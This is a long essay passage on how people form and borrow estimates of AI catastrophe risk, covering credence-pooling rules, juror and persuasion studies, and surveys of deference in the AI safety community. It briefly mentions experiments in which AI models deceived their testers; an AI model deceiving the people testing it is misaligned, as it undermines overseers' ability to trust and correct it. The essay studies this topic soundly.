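Even if she knew who her peers were and gave them equal weight, she would need a rule for combining the figures. Lewis concedes in his notes that simple averaging doesn't quite work, and borrows a counterexample from Hal Finney. Two coins have both landed heads. You have seen only the first and another person has seen only the second, so each of you puts the chance of two heads at 1/2, and the average is also 1/2. But once you hear each other's figures, you can both be certain that both coins landed heads, because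 anyone who had seen tails would have said zero. Averaging fails here because each of you has evidence that the other lacks.

Suppose the engineer, with her impression of 5%, hears a single report of 50% from someone exactly as reliable as she is. The three rules below all treat the two people alike, since swapping their figures would change nothing. (Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 5% is 1 to 19 and 50% is 1 to 1.)

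| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.05 + 0.50) / 2 | 27.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | √(1/19 × 1/1) ≈ 0.229 to 1 | about 18.7% |
| Multiplying odds, from an even prior | 1/19 × 1/1 = 1 to 19 | 5% |

Multiplying the odds is the proposal of Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. They call it Upco, and for two credences p and q it gives

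pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Upco matches ordinary Bayesian updating if two people started at even odds, collected separate evidence and are equally good at judging it. On those assumptions, someone who says 50% has evidence that favours neither side on balance, so the engineer has no reason to change their own credence.

But a person who says 50% about AI catastrophe may have started much lower and then found the arguments alarming. Easwaran and colleagues allow for this by changing the starting point. Southern California is sunny about 80% of the time, so if someone there tells you that Saturday has an 80% chance of sun, you learn nothing. If the engineer and her friend both started at 10%, her reading roughly halved the odds and his multiplied them by nine, and combining both changes gives about 32%. If they both started at 5%, her reading left her credence unchanged, and she should move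 to his 50%.

The even starting point also depends on how people divide the possibilities. With three outcomes (extinction, a lesser disaster, or neither), an even start gives extinction one chance in three. If both people split their remaining probability equally between the other two outcomes, the same reports of 5% and 50% now combine to 9.5%.

The two means suit people who have looked at the same evidence. If two readers of the same essays both say 5%, either mean stays at 5%. Upco lowers that to 0.3%, as though each reader had found separate reasons to be reassured. The means differ mainly in how far a very low figure pulls them down. If the engineer's impression were 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 27.5% to about 25%, while the geometric mean would fall from 18.7% to about 3%.

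Raising both people's odds to the power of 1/2 before applying Upco also gives the geometric mean. Easwaran and colleagues apply fractional powers to the odds of other people whose opinions overlap, such as two peers who have already conferred and agreed on one figure. They would leave the engineer's own odds unchanged, so they wouldn't recommend the geometric mean here.

When people have separate evidence, averaging their credences wastes some of it. Suppose two people watch a horse race and each is 80% sure that Horse A won. After comparing notes, they should be more than 80% sure. Upco gives 94%, but any average gives only 80%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes a result showing that, for opinions about objective chances such as a coin's bias, using Upco is exactly equivalent to adding the other person's evidence to your own.

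Most people who argue about AI risk are probably more like another pair in Easwaran and colleagues' paper, two meteorologists with the same data. One puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. They have no separate evidence about the weather, but each has interpreted the data separately, so the paper applies Upco to the question of what the data support. Both end up at 50%, which is also the simple average. If both had said 55%, they would have moved to 58%, because their agreement would have given each some reassurance that they had read the data correctly. For the engineer and a friend who have read the same essays, something close to an average therefore seems more sensible than multiplying their odds. The same reasoning wouldn't apply to a friend who had tested unreleased models and so had separate evidence.

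An engineer who averages her credence with a peer's after every conversation will give too much weight to whoever spoke last. If she starts at 0.3 and meets a peer at 0.5 and then another at 0.8, she ends at 0.6. If she meets them in the opposite order, she ends at 0.525. Averaging all three figures at once gives 0.533. She can weight everyone equally by keeping the original figures and averaging them once, provided that her peers haven't already averaged one another's views into theirs.

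### Which credence to act on

The all-things-considered credence is normally the one to act on because it is the person's best estimate. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and would save the engineer 100 if the catastrophe happened. It is worth taking if the chance is above 10%, so she would decline it if she acted on her impression of 5% and take it if she acted on her all-things-considered 20%. Declining it would mean ignoring evidence she accepts. Deferring also saves time. Michael Plant commented under Aird's post that when his doctor prescribes something for a minor ailment, it hardly seems worth checking the reasoning.

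Scott Sumner, whose judgement Yudkowsky preferred to the Bank of Japan's, applies this to himself. In a passage Lewis quotes, Sumner says that economists like him should reach their conclusions independently of the consensus, like worker ants nudging the profession towards the truth. But he thinks anyone who became dictator should carry out the policy the consensus favours, because from far enough away there is no objective reason to prefer his view to Paul Krugman's. Sumner therefore uses his own impression for research but would use the consensus for policy, where his mistakes would affect other people.

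Aird's norm makes no such exception for research. A commenter called xccf gave three reasons for following the impression in research and career decisions, one of which concerns the community as a whole. Suppose a hundred people have studied the question, and eighty have the impression that extinction is the greatest danger, while twenty think a permanent dystopia is. If they all act on their impressions, twenty of them work on dystopia, which roughly matches the group's uncertainty. If they all defer to one another first, they may all conclude that extinction is more likely, and nobody works on dystopia.

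Aird only partly disagreed. He pointed out that people's skills differ more than their money does. Alice may think that X matters most while being much better suited to Y, which Bob thinks matters most. If they trust each other's judgement, it may be best for Alice to do Y and Bob to do X. An economy would work badly if everyone chose whichever of plumbing, politics or physics they thought most important, regardless of talent. Aird also thought it would be inefficient for everyone to form a well-informed impression of every question relevant to a career. He added that a group that shares one estimate can still spread its efforts if it keeps track of how uncertain the estimate is. xccf replied that people also need to know what everyone else is already working on. A job offer can help, because it suggests that someone with a wider view thinks the work needs more people.

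xccf's other reasons concerned the individual, and Aird agreed with both. People understand their own impressions better than the views they defer to. The engineer might leave her job to work on AI systems escaping human control, and then discover that her friends had been worried about terrorists using AI to make weapons. She had adopted their number without knowing what it was about. People also tend to work harder on a plan that makes sense to them. The forum post *Deferring* adds a cost that builds up over time, which is that people who defer get less practice in testing their own views and so take longer to master a subject. The post also separates deferring because someone knows better from deferring because a formal or social rule requires it. An employee who follows her manager's research plan may not have changed her credence at all.

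Another commenter, Emrik, suggested that how much people defer should depend on their role. Someone whose main value to a community lies in sharing opinions should concentrate on how things work and give less attention to what other people think. Her beliefs will then be less useful for her own decisions but more useful for others to hear. A fund manager decides where money goes, so he should use all the evidence available, including other people's opinions. A fuller version of the proposal adds explorers, who look for ideas that the rest of the field has missed. An explorer can make mistakes that others in the field would not, as long as she is right about something they have wrong.

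Much of this is compatible with acting on the all-things-considered credence. Suppose a researcher's impression is that a neglected method for making AI safe has a 40% chance of working, but she puts it at 5% all things considered because nearly everyone else in the field thinks it is hopeless. If hundreds of people are already refining the standard methods and nobody is testing hers, a 5% chance of finding something important may be worth more than anything she could add to their work. Her impression led her to the idea, but the 5% is enough to justify working on it for a few years. Her motivation and understanding count too, since they affect how much good her work is likely to do. She would have to act on her impression instead only if she couldn't keep working on something she expected to fail.

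Lewis thinks that may be true of many people. He relies on researchers like her, because if everyone deferred to the experts, nobody would discover anything or find out when the experts were wrong. In principle she can pursue her method while admitting that it will probably fail, but he suspects that few people could bear to spend their lives that way, and that those who do groundbreaking research may have to be overconfident.

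## Whether a person can keep the two estimates apart

The engineer settled on 5% before she heard her friends' figures, so she only has to remember her own. Many people hear a famous person's estimate first and read the arguments later, if at all. To report an independent impression, they have to set aside an estimate they already know. Unless they can do that, keeping two estimates can't reduce borrowed fear or double counting.

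Some people who have tried to keep the two estimates apart find it hard. A commenter under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggested holding them separately, but added that this is often confusing and that "they bleed into each other over time". Another forum user, who took part in a 2022 survey about whom people defer to on when advanced AI will arrive, thought they had probably answered "inside view", meaning that they relied on their own reasoning. After seeing the results, they decided that it had mostly been confusion, quarrels with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the people around them. Two well-known forecasts, Ajeya Cotra's 2040 or 2050 and Daniel Kokotajlo's five to seven years, had shaped what felt like their own opinion. They would have given both forecasts less weight if they had been seeing them for the first time.

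These are only two people's accounts of their own minds. Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which people hear someone else's p(doom) and then try to say what they would think without it, but psychologists have studied several similar tasks.

### Jurors who have heard too much

Barnett compared forming an independent impression to being a juror who has to ignore an illegally obtained video. Researchers have often tested whether people can do this. In a mock trial, some volunteers hear inadmissible evidence and the judge tells them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 such studies, with 8,474 participants in total. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it supported, and the judge's instruction did not eliminate the effect.

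More recent experiments give an idea of how much remains. Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, had American volunteers listen to about five minutes of deliberately ambiguous evidence against a man accused of stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe. Some of them also learned that an illegal phone tap had recorded him admitting it. The confession multiplied the odds of a guilty vote by 12.5. Engel and colleagues then tried four ways of getting other volunteers, about 88 for each, to disregard it. Converting their odds into percentages gives these results:

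| What the jurors heard | Guilty votes |
|---|---|
| No confession | 56% |
| Confession, with no instruction | 94% |
| Confession, and an instruction to disregard it | 82% |
| Confession, and an explanation that the phone tap violated the defendant's rights | 83% |
| Confession, and a 50-cent bonus for voting like most jurors who hadn't heard it | 75% |
| Confession, and a request to make an effort because disregarding it is difficult | 75% |

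All four helped, but even the best removed only about half of the extra guilty votes. The bonus looks most like a request for an independent impression, because it made people consider how the case would look to someone who had never heard the confession. But its result is hard to interpret, because most of the jurors who hadn't heard the confession voted guilty. Anyone who could reconstruct their view perfectly would also have voted guilty to earn the 50 cents.

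Engel and colleagues first planned to study a different kind of forbidden evidence, the defendant's criminal past. They tried five versions, and none significantly affected the verdicts. Perhaps jurors can easily ignore information they don't think tells them much.

That would fit the explanation in Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Intentionally Biased*, who argue that people can generally ignore information but often don't want to. About 70% of their participants thought that using the information they were supposed to ignore would make their answers more accurate. In another of their studies, people had to predict how someone else would answer a multiple-choice question. Dietvorst and Simonsohn first asked them whether they would use the correct answer if they had it, and then gave it to some of them at random. Knowing the answer distorted the predictions only of people who had said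 they would use it. And in a mock murder trial with 571 participants, guilty votes fell when the judge explained what would follow if courts allowed searches without a warrant. (The explanation that Engel and colleagues gave their jurors, which was about the defendant's constitutional rights, worked no better than a bare instruction.)

If people fail to set information aside mostly because they are unwilling to, those who want to keep two estimates are better placed than jurors. A juror who ignores a genuine confession may have to let a thief go, but the engineer loses nothing by setting her friends' opinion aside, because she takes it into account when she works out her all-things-considered credence.

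It is less clear that training would help. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) tested a combination of four techniques in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* Jurors promised in advance to disregard inadmissible evidence and wrote advice for future jurors, the judge gave a reason for excluding the evidence, and the defence lawyer questioned why the prosecution had brought it up. In an experiment with 624 participants, the odds of a conviction were 1.47 times as high with the judge's instruction alone as with all four techniques, a difference that only just reached significance on a one-tailed test. But the inadmissible evidence, an old conviction, hadn't measurably changed the verdicts to begin with. Jurors who received all four techniques convicted less often, if anything, than jurors who had never heard of the old conviction, so the techniques may just have made them more lenient.

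In most respects, someone thinking about AI risk has a harder task than these jurors. A judge asks jurors to disregard one piece of evidence they heard a few minutes earlier, whereas a reader has picked up opinions for years from friends, podcasts and headlines, often in the same sentence as the arguments. Startling opinions, such as "AI will almost certainly kill everyone", may also be harder to set aside. In two experiments, Karam, Warner and a colleague (2009) found that mock jurors could disregard neutral evidence but not unusual evidence. Researchers can also measure the jurors' error by comparing them with a group that never heard the confession, but a reader has no estimate from before she heard other people's opinions. The jury studies can't show how far a credence would drift, because a verdict is either guilty or not guilty.

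### Forgetting whose opinion it was

After a few months, a reader may remember a claim about AI and have no idea who made it. The reader then may not know which beliefs to set aside when forming an independent impression, whereas a juror told to disregard evidence at least knows which evidence to disregard.

During the Second World War, researchers found that an army propaganda film had changed soldiers' opinions more nine weeks after they saw it than five days after. Psychologists call such a delayed increase the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people first discount a message because they distrust its source, and later remember the message without connecting it to the source. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) describes the effect as "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate" and reports a long series of experiments to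 find out when it occurs.

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) pooled 72 sets of results in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*. Among people who had been given a reason to distrust the message, agreement rose over time by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. It rose by the same amount among people who had seen no message, so on average the message had no delayed effect. The message did have a delayed effect when people learned the reason for distrust only after reading it and had been able and motivated to think about its arguments. Their agreement rose by about 0.25 standard deviations. The increase also tended to be larger where fewer people remembered the reason for distrust, although only 11 of the data sets included that information.

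Someone could make this mistake about AI. She might hear a detailed argument that the chance of catastrophe is 90%, learn at the end that the speaker sells survival shelters, and dismiss the argument. Six months later, she might find 90% strangely plausible.

The engineer's case is different, because she trusts her friends. Kumkale and Albarracín found that messages from credible sources lost influence over time, by about 0.21 standard deviations. The sleeper effect therefore gives little reason to expect a respected scientist's p(doom) to grow more persuasive after one hearing. But a listener may still be influenced by the estimate after forgetting whose it was, and then cannot set it aside as testimony. In the early studies, people could usually still name the distrusted source when asked, though they had stopped connecting it with the message. Asking "who told me that?" can therefore help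 even with a belief that feels like one's own.

Newer research on false news is mixed. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) reports that warnings attached to fake stories helped only briefly. In *Debriefing works* (2023), by contrast, researchers told about 1,500 people that the news stories they had read were invented, and at a later follow-up the average rating of the stories' truthfulness had fallen from 29 to 21. Some participants still seemed to remember the invented events without naming the earlier study as the source. Readers of AI estimates will also get less help than these participants did, because nobody will tell them afterward which opinions to forget.

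Repetition is a further difficulty. *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021), a study with 608 participants, found that statements people had seen before seemed truer to them than new ones, whether the repetition came within minutes or a month later. The effect shrank with time, which is the opposite of what should happen if forgetting the source were its main cause. A p(doom) that comes up every week never gets the chance to fade, so it may feel right partly because it is familiar. (It may also work as an anchor, a first number that pulls later guesses towards it.)

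### Signs that a view is borrowed

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Tools for deferring gracefully* lists signs that a person may be deferring without noticing. They may associate an idea with someone in particular, or it may seem obviously reasonable to them. They may not easily bring to mind the evidence for it, any doubts about that evidence, or what the world would look like if the idea were false. They may also feel nervous about saying the opposite, or faintly superior to a newcomer who doesn't know what all the informed people know.

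Benson-Tilsen offers these five signs as reasons to check, not as proof, and he cites no test of how well they work. Some would give false alarms. A careful scholar associates ideas with people because she remembers where she read them, and someone whose own impression is 1% may be nervous about saying so in a room full of pessimists. The association with a person also disappears once she forgets the person, which is when the idea feels most like hers. Trouble recalling the evidence seems the most useful of the five, because it doesn't depend on remembering a source and anyone can check for it by trying to write the evidence down.

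His advice to state what would change your mind is also useful, especially because the answer can be about people as well as facts. His example is whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. He couldn't easily assess an argument about the virus's genes, but he would trust an expert less if the expert's credentials were fake or their earlier arguments had turned out wrong. A reader who puts AI catastrophe at 20% can list what would change her mind, preferably without looking anything up. If the list contains items such as "developers can reliably detect when a model is deceiving them", she probably has some view of her own. If every item is like "Hinton changes his mind", the 20% is Hinton's estimate rather than hers.

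### Ways of forming and recording an impression

The simplest remedy is to write down an estimate before looking at anyone else's. That way, people have no other estimates to disregard, and they have a record to check if they later misremember their 5% as 12%. Most people who care about AI risk have already seen others' estimates for extinction, but they can still do this for narrower questions on which they haven't heard a number, such as whether a particular safety method will still work in three years.

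Writing down an estimate may make it harder to revise. The University of Iowa's *New study shows people are reluctant to change their minds* describes research on students who traded contracts on the box-office takings of 18 new films. Before trading, they had to explain in writing the reasoning behind their forecasts. When the first weekend's takings came in, prices hardly moved, because the traders stuck to their initial estimates. An engineer who has carefully justified her 5% estimate might likewise move too little when she hears from people who know more. This is a guess, but keeping two estimates might make it easier for her to update, since she could change her all-things-considered credence without changing her independent impression.

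Breaking the question into steps helps a person find where other people's opinions have influenced her estimate. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents an online tree of the ways AI could cause a disaster, made by a team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp. Users set their own probability for each branch, see how much the result changes when they alter an assumption, and compare their answers with other people's to find out where they disagree. Someone who has heard twenty estimates of extinction risk may never have heard one for a particular branch, so she can estimate that branch fairly independently. But she may also adjust the branches until the total reaches the figure she expected.

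Recording sources makes up for poor memory. Benson-Tilsen recommends saying where an idea came from whenever you repeat it, and separating what you are adding from what you are passing on. Instead of "I think AI alignment is hard", a person might say that all the experts whose writing makes sense to her think so, but she hasn't tried it herself. Her contribution is her judgement about whose writing makes sense. For a probability, a note such as "30%, from Maya, who had read the same essays as me" would let her remove the figure later or avoid counting it twice. However, she can't record influences as subtle as a colleague's raised eyebrow, or everything her community takes for granted.

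None of these habits will give an independent impression to somebody who has never looked into the question. In *Minimal-trust investigations*, Karnofsky describes a laborious way to form one, by suspending trust in other people's judgement and studying a narrow question until you can keep up with the experts on it. He did this for the claim that insecticide-treated bed nets are a cheap way to prevent malaria. He read the main review and many of the studies behind it, and found that in some of the original trials staff had visited homes every day or week to check that people were using the nets, while modern charities do nothing like that. The latest randomised trial had finished in 2001, and none of the trials had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now hand out. Some of the "data" showing that malaria fell where nets arrived turned out to be estimates from a model built on the assumption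 that nets reduce malaria.

After this investigation, his view of bed nets had changed little, but he knew why he held it and what might be wrong with it. He says that he can't investigate like this often and that 99% of what he believes rests on some kind of trust. A full investigation of AI catastrophe isn't possible, since there are no trials of extinction. A reader could still investigate one premise, for example by repeating a published experiment on deception in a small model.

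Karnofsky also uses these investigations to choose whom to trust. He studies a small part of a subject thoroughly, looks for people who reason well about that part, and then trusts them more on the rest. That should improve his all-things-considered credence on the whole subject, but he gains an independent impression only of the part he studied.

### Starting from 20%

Suppose a history teacher has heard on several podcasts that the chance of AI wiping out humanity is 20%. A friend asks him for his own estimate, leaving the podcasts aside. The only number that comes to mind is 20%, so he tries splitting the question into three steps. He puts the chance that companies build AI capable of overpowering humanity at 80%. If they do, he thinks there is a 50% chance that it pursues aims nobody wanted and that nobody manages to correct it. If that happens too, he thinks there is a 50% chance that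 it wipes out humanity. Multiplying the three gives exactly 20%, so he ought to suspect that the number from the podcasts influenced his estimates for the steps.

He can check by imagining that every podcast had said 2% and asking which of his answers he would still give. The 80% came from forecasters he would still believe, so he can keep it, provided he says where he got it. He has some reasons for the 50% chance of uncorrected aims. He has read about experiments in which models deceived their testers and about methods that reduced the deception, and he can name results that would change his mind. If the podcasts had said 2%, he would lower his estimate to perhaps 20%, and after a frightening podcast he might raise it to 60%, but he can't see how the experiments would support a figure outside that range.

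He has no reasons at all for the last 50%. He wrote it because it sounded fair and made the total look right, and he would have accepted 10% or 90% just as easily. Putting the lowest and highest answers through the calculation gives

0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 2%

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 43%.

So the teacher has recovered his reasons about uncorrected aims, a rough range for that step, and the point where the forecasters influenced his reasoning. If he once sent his sister a message saying "probably 5%", he can recover that too, though he knew less at the time. He can't find out what figure he would give today if he had never heard 20%. On Barnett's definition he doesn't need to, since only his present judgement counts. But he also can't tell whether the experiments on deception would have worried him as much if he hadn't already heard so many worried people. That does matter, because his range for uncorrected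 aims depends on how much those experiments worry him.

To answer his friend accurately, he should say that he has no independent impression of the overall probability. He can add that, from his own reading, the chance of uncorrected aims seems to be between 20% and 60%, and that he would bet on 20% for extinction because people he trusts say so. He can still act on the 20%. Benson-Tilsen thinks it is respectable to defer openly, and disapproves only of people who pretend they haven't deferred.

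If the teacher later studies how an AI might kill people, and his range narrows to between 15% and 25%, he can report about 20% as his impression. He shouldn't pick a different number just to prove he thought for himself. Some mock jurors overcorrect when a judge tells them to disregard evidence, and a reader anxious to seem independent could easily do the same.

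## How far estimates of AI catastrophe are borrowed

The history teacher knew that his 20% came from podcasts. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke suspected that many effective altruists were less aware of their sources. People were exchanging timelines, meaning dates by which they expected powerful AI, as though each of them had worked one out, though everything the community knew about the matter might come from the same ten or so people. Clarke gave ten only as an example and hadn't counted. The evidence was that people seldom explained how they had arrived at a date. Clarke added that people could also be clearer about deference when they discuss p(doom), but didn't guess how many sources those estimates had.

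One commenter under the post had tried to trace such a belief in 2018, when more than a dozen people said that AI would very soon reach a certain level of ability. They said they believed this because smart people they trusted did. The commenter questioned a couple of them further and traced the belief to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but almost none of the people who had borrowed the belief could explain it.

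Another commenter described borrowing their view of the danger itself. They read Yudkowsky's essay series, the Sequences, in 2014 and 2015 and felt that the case for worrying about AI made sense. But they were mostly deferring to Yudkowsky, because they had noticed that he was much smarter than they were.

### Whom people said they deferred to

In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered a survey, to which Clarke had invited readers, about whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports that the two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra, who devised the bio anchors framework, and the respondents' own independent impressions. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next,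 each named about twice as often as anyone further down. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order only slightly.

Some of these people hold similar views for similar reasons. Clarke and McCaffary therefore also counted Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and bio anchors as one cluster, named after the funder Open Philanthropy, and grouped Yudkowsky with MIRI, the research institute he helped found. A respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano may have been citing fewer than three separate sources.

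When these 91 people deferred, they often deferred to one of five people, which fits Clarke's suspicion. Many respondents named themselves, which doesn't fit it, but there are reasons to discount some of those answers. Anyone could take part, and one commenter on the results suggested that people with views of their own were keener to respond because "it's cool to say you have inside views". Another thought that even anonymous respondents might not like admitting to themselves that they had no view, and suggested the heading "Who do people claim to defer to?" Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much checking turns a borrowed view into an independent one. Some of the less popular people on the list probably defer to the more popular ones.

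The survey is four years old and covered estimates of when AI will arrive. Someone who borrows Cotra's date of 2040 may still have her own opinion about whether AI arriving then would cause a catastrophe. No one seems to have asked people the same question about catastrophe.

### How much weight Yudkowsky deserves

The closest thing to evidence about borrowed estimates of catastrophe comes from a dispute about Yudkowsky. He claimed in a 2022 essay that humanity was virtually certain to die and could only hope to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel pointed out that the essay affected readers strongly despite containing no important new argument, and concluded that they were responding simply to the fact that Yudkowsky believed this. This inference is reasonable, but Garfinkel was describing how upset readers were, and he had no figures for their credences before and after reading it. Readers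 who already thought catastrophe likely might still have been upset by how bluntly the essay put it.

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argued from Yudkowsky's record that people should give his estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. In 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement, with little computing power, writing an AI that would improve itself and soon take over the world. Progress since then has required enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked these examples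 and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty in 1999. Garfinkel's own estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century was in the low to middle single digits, in percent.

He also noted that Yudkowsky isn't asking anyone to defer to him. Yudkowsky has set out his arguments at great length so that people can judge them. He has also often warned against deferring too much, so people who borrow his near-certainty are going against his advice.

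The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that Garfinkel was judging Yudkowsky by the wrong standard. He argued that anyone doing original work will get things wrong, and that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made a big claim. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thought deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and for that purpose originality matters more than calibration, which is how well someone's probabilities match how often things happen. He would defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's. As evidence, he cited how far effective altruists had moved towards Yudkowsky over the previous decade. That shift is weaker evidence than Ngo suggests, because if they moved by deferring to Yudkowsky, their agreement doesn't confirm that he was right.

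Garfinkel answered that a person can be unusually original without giving unusually good probability estimates. By 2022 the community already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, showed how much the exact estimate can matter. Preventing a pandemic from wiping out humanity achieves little if AI is going to wipe it out anyway. If the chance of doom from AI is 50%, the value of such work falls by half, but if it is 99.99%, the value falls by a factor of 10,000. Shah had heard secondhand that Yudkowsky's estimate was 99.99%, but he became less sure of this when someone else in the discussion doubted it. At 99%, the factor would be only 100. Even a specialist in the same small field could therefore be unsure which estimate he would be borrowing, and the difference could change the value of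 the work by a factor of 100.

Ngo didn't want people to borrow single numbers at all. He recommended deferring to whole worldviews, meaning connected sets of beliefs about how AI will develop and what would help. Someone who adopts Yudkowsky's probability of doom but keeps a conventional view of which research is useful ends up with a combination that nobody has thought through. Ngo also doubted that the exact probability would change many decisions. Suppose a project is worth funding only if Yudkowsky's main claims are right. Yudkowsky puts that at 90% and Ngo puts it at 10%. A funder who halves Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence, and then gives it 30% of the weight, gets

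0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205.

That is about twice Ngo's own figure, and he thought a factor of two was small compared with everything else a funder doesn't know. Shah replied that funders choose between projects, and that his and Yudkowsky's views on which project is better could differ by factors of thousands.

A few weeks later, in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022), Ngo proposed following the advice of several worldviews instead of averaging their credences. A funder might let each worldview direct a share of the money. Shah thought this reasonable, but pointed out that cutting a worldview's share from 50% to 30% still moves a fifth of the budget. He seems to be right, since people who borrow advice instead of credences still have to decide how much of it to take from Yudkowsky.

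During the exchange, Ngo said that, on his inside view, Yudkowsky's worldview had a 15 or 20% chance of being right. He thought his all-things-considered estimate was about the same, because deferring to Yudkowsky cancelled out deferring to all the people who think Yudkowsky is completely wrong. A person's estimate can therefore stay about the same even when they give other people's opinions a lot of weight.

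Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't properly supported his main claim. He had set out Yudkowsky's mistakes without weighing them carefully against the years Yudkowsky had spent on the subject and his part in founding it. He also regretted not explaining how he chose the examples. He had read old papers and mailing lists, come away with a poor impression of Yudkowsky's forecasts, and later written down the cases that came to mind first. In hindsight, he would have qualified or dropped one of them, about an argument from the theory of rational choice. But he still thought that the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also still thought that deference to Yudkowsky, direct or indirect, significantly influenced many people's views, though neither he nor Ngo tried to measure how many.

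### Which credence surveys collect

More recent surveys do ask about catastrophe, but it is hard to tell whether people are giving their independent impressions or their all-things-considered credences. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

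The question doesn't mention AI, so the answers cover every cause. It also doesn't specify whether respondents should set aside other people's opinions. "What is the probability" is most naturally read as a request for a best estimate, which would be an all-things-considered credence. But effective altruists have encouraged one another for years to share their independent impressions, and some of the 59 respondents may have done that. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One would not count a future in which humans deliberately handed control to a successor species that kept many of their values.

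A critic of the survey objected that the organisers invited people partly because they already shared certain ideas, gave them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then reported that leaders agreed. One of the organisers accepted that some people had read the memos before answering, but thought it likely that many had not and that many had already considered the questions before the survey. The critic was mainly concerned with answers about where money should go, but people who attend the same meetings and read the same memos have also had plenty of chances to learn one another's p(doom).

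The other recent surveys don't separate the two estimates either:

- Organisers of an event at Harvard adapted a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, who had given the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the researchers' median was 5%, while the median answer in the Harvard audience, before the event began, was between 40% and 60%. Neither group had instructions to set other people's opinions aside.
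- Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, had 111 AI experts rate how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". An expert could agree because she had examined the risks or because her colleagues say so.
- In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public gave the likelihood that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity. A likelihood can be either estimate.

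The two are easy to mix up, even for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and runs this last survey in repeated waves. According to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*, one early question was framed around what other people would conclude, but the institute first reported the answers as the respondents' own probabilities and corrected the report after readers objected.

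Some researchers let experts influence one another on purpose. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the judgements of 272 experts, who thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. They used the Delphi method. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts rated each risk anonymously, saw their peers' reasoning, and revised their ratings, over three rounds in late 2025. The final figures don't show how many revisions came from a peer's argument and how many from deference.

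Published lists of famous people's estimates have the same defect. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20%, which is his all-things-considered credence, whereas *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts him at about 50%, which is his independent impression. A reader who compares Hinton's 10 to 20% with somebody else's unadjusted figure may think the two people disagree about the arguments when they disagree only about how much to defer to other people.

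### Whether disagreement shows independence

The spread of answers at the 2026 summit rules out one kind of heavy borrowing, in which everyone starts with an impression and moves the same large fraction of the way towards the group's average. The answers had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 24 percentage points. If the 59 leaders had all moved 60% of the way, as the engineer did towards her friends, their answers would be only 40% as spread out as their impressions, so the impressions would need a standard deviation of about 60 points. But probabilities must lie between 0 and 100%, and with an average of 34% their standard deviation can't exceed about 47 points. So the leaders can't all have moved much more than halfway.

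This assumes that everyone defers to the same average, but in practice people choose different authorities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yudkowsky's estimate as above 95%, Dan Hendrycks's as above 80%, Karnofsky's as 50%, Christiano's as 46%, Yoshua Bengio's as 20% and Hinton's as 10 to 20%. If sixty people who had never thought about AI split evenly among these six and copied their estimates, their answers would have a standard deviation of about 29 points. They would disagree more than the leaders did, even though none of them had formed an independent impression.

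Some disagreement may come from how people are asked for estimates rather than from their reasoning. When researchers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. Another group, who answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events, gave a median of 1 in 30 million. These people hadn't borrowed their estimates from an expert, but the way the question was put apparently had a large influence on their answers.

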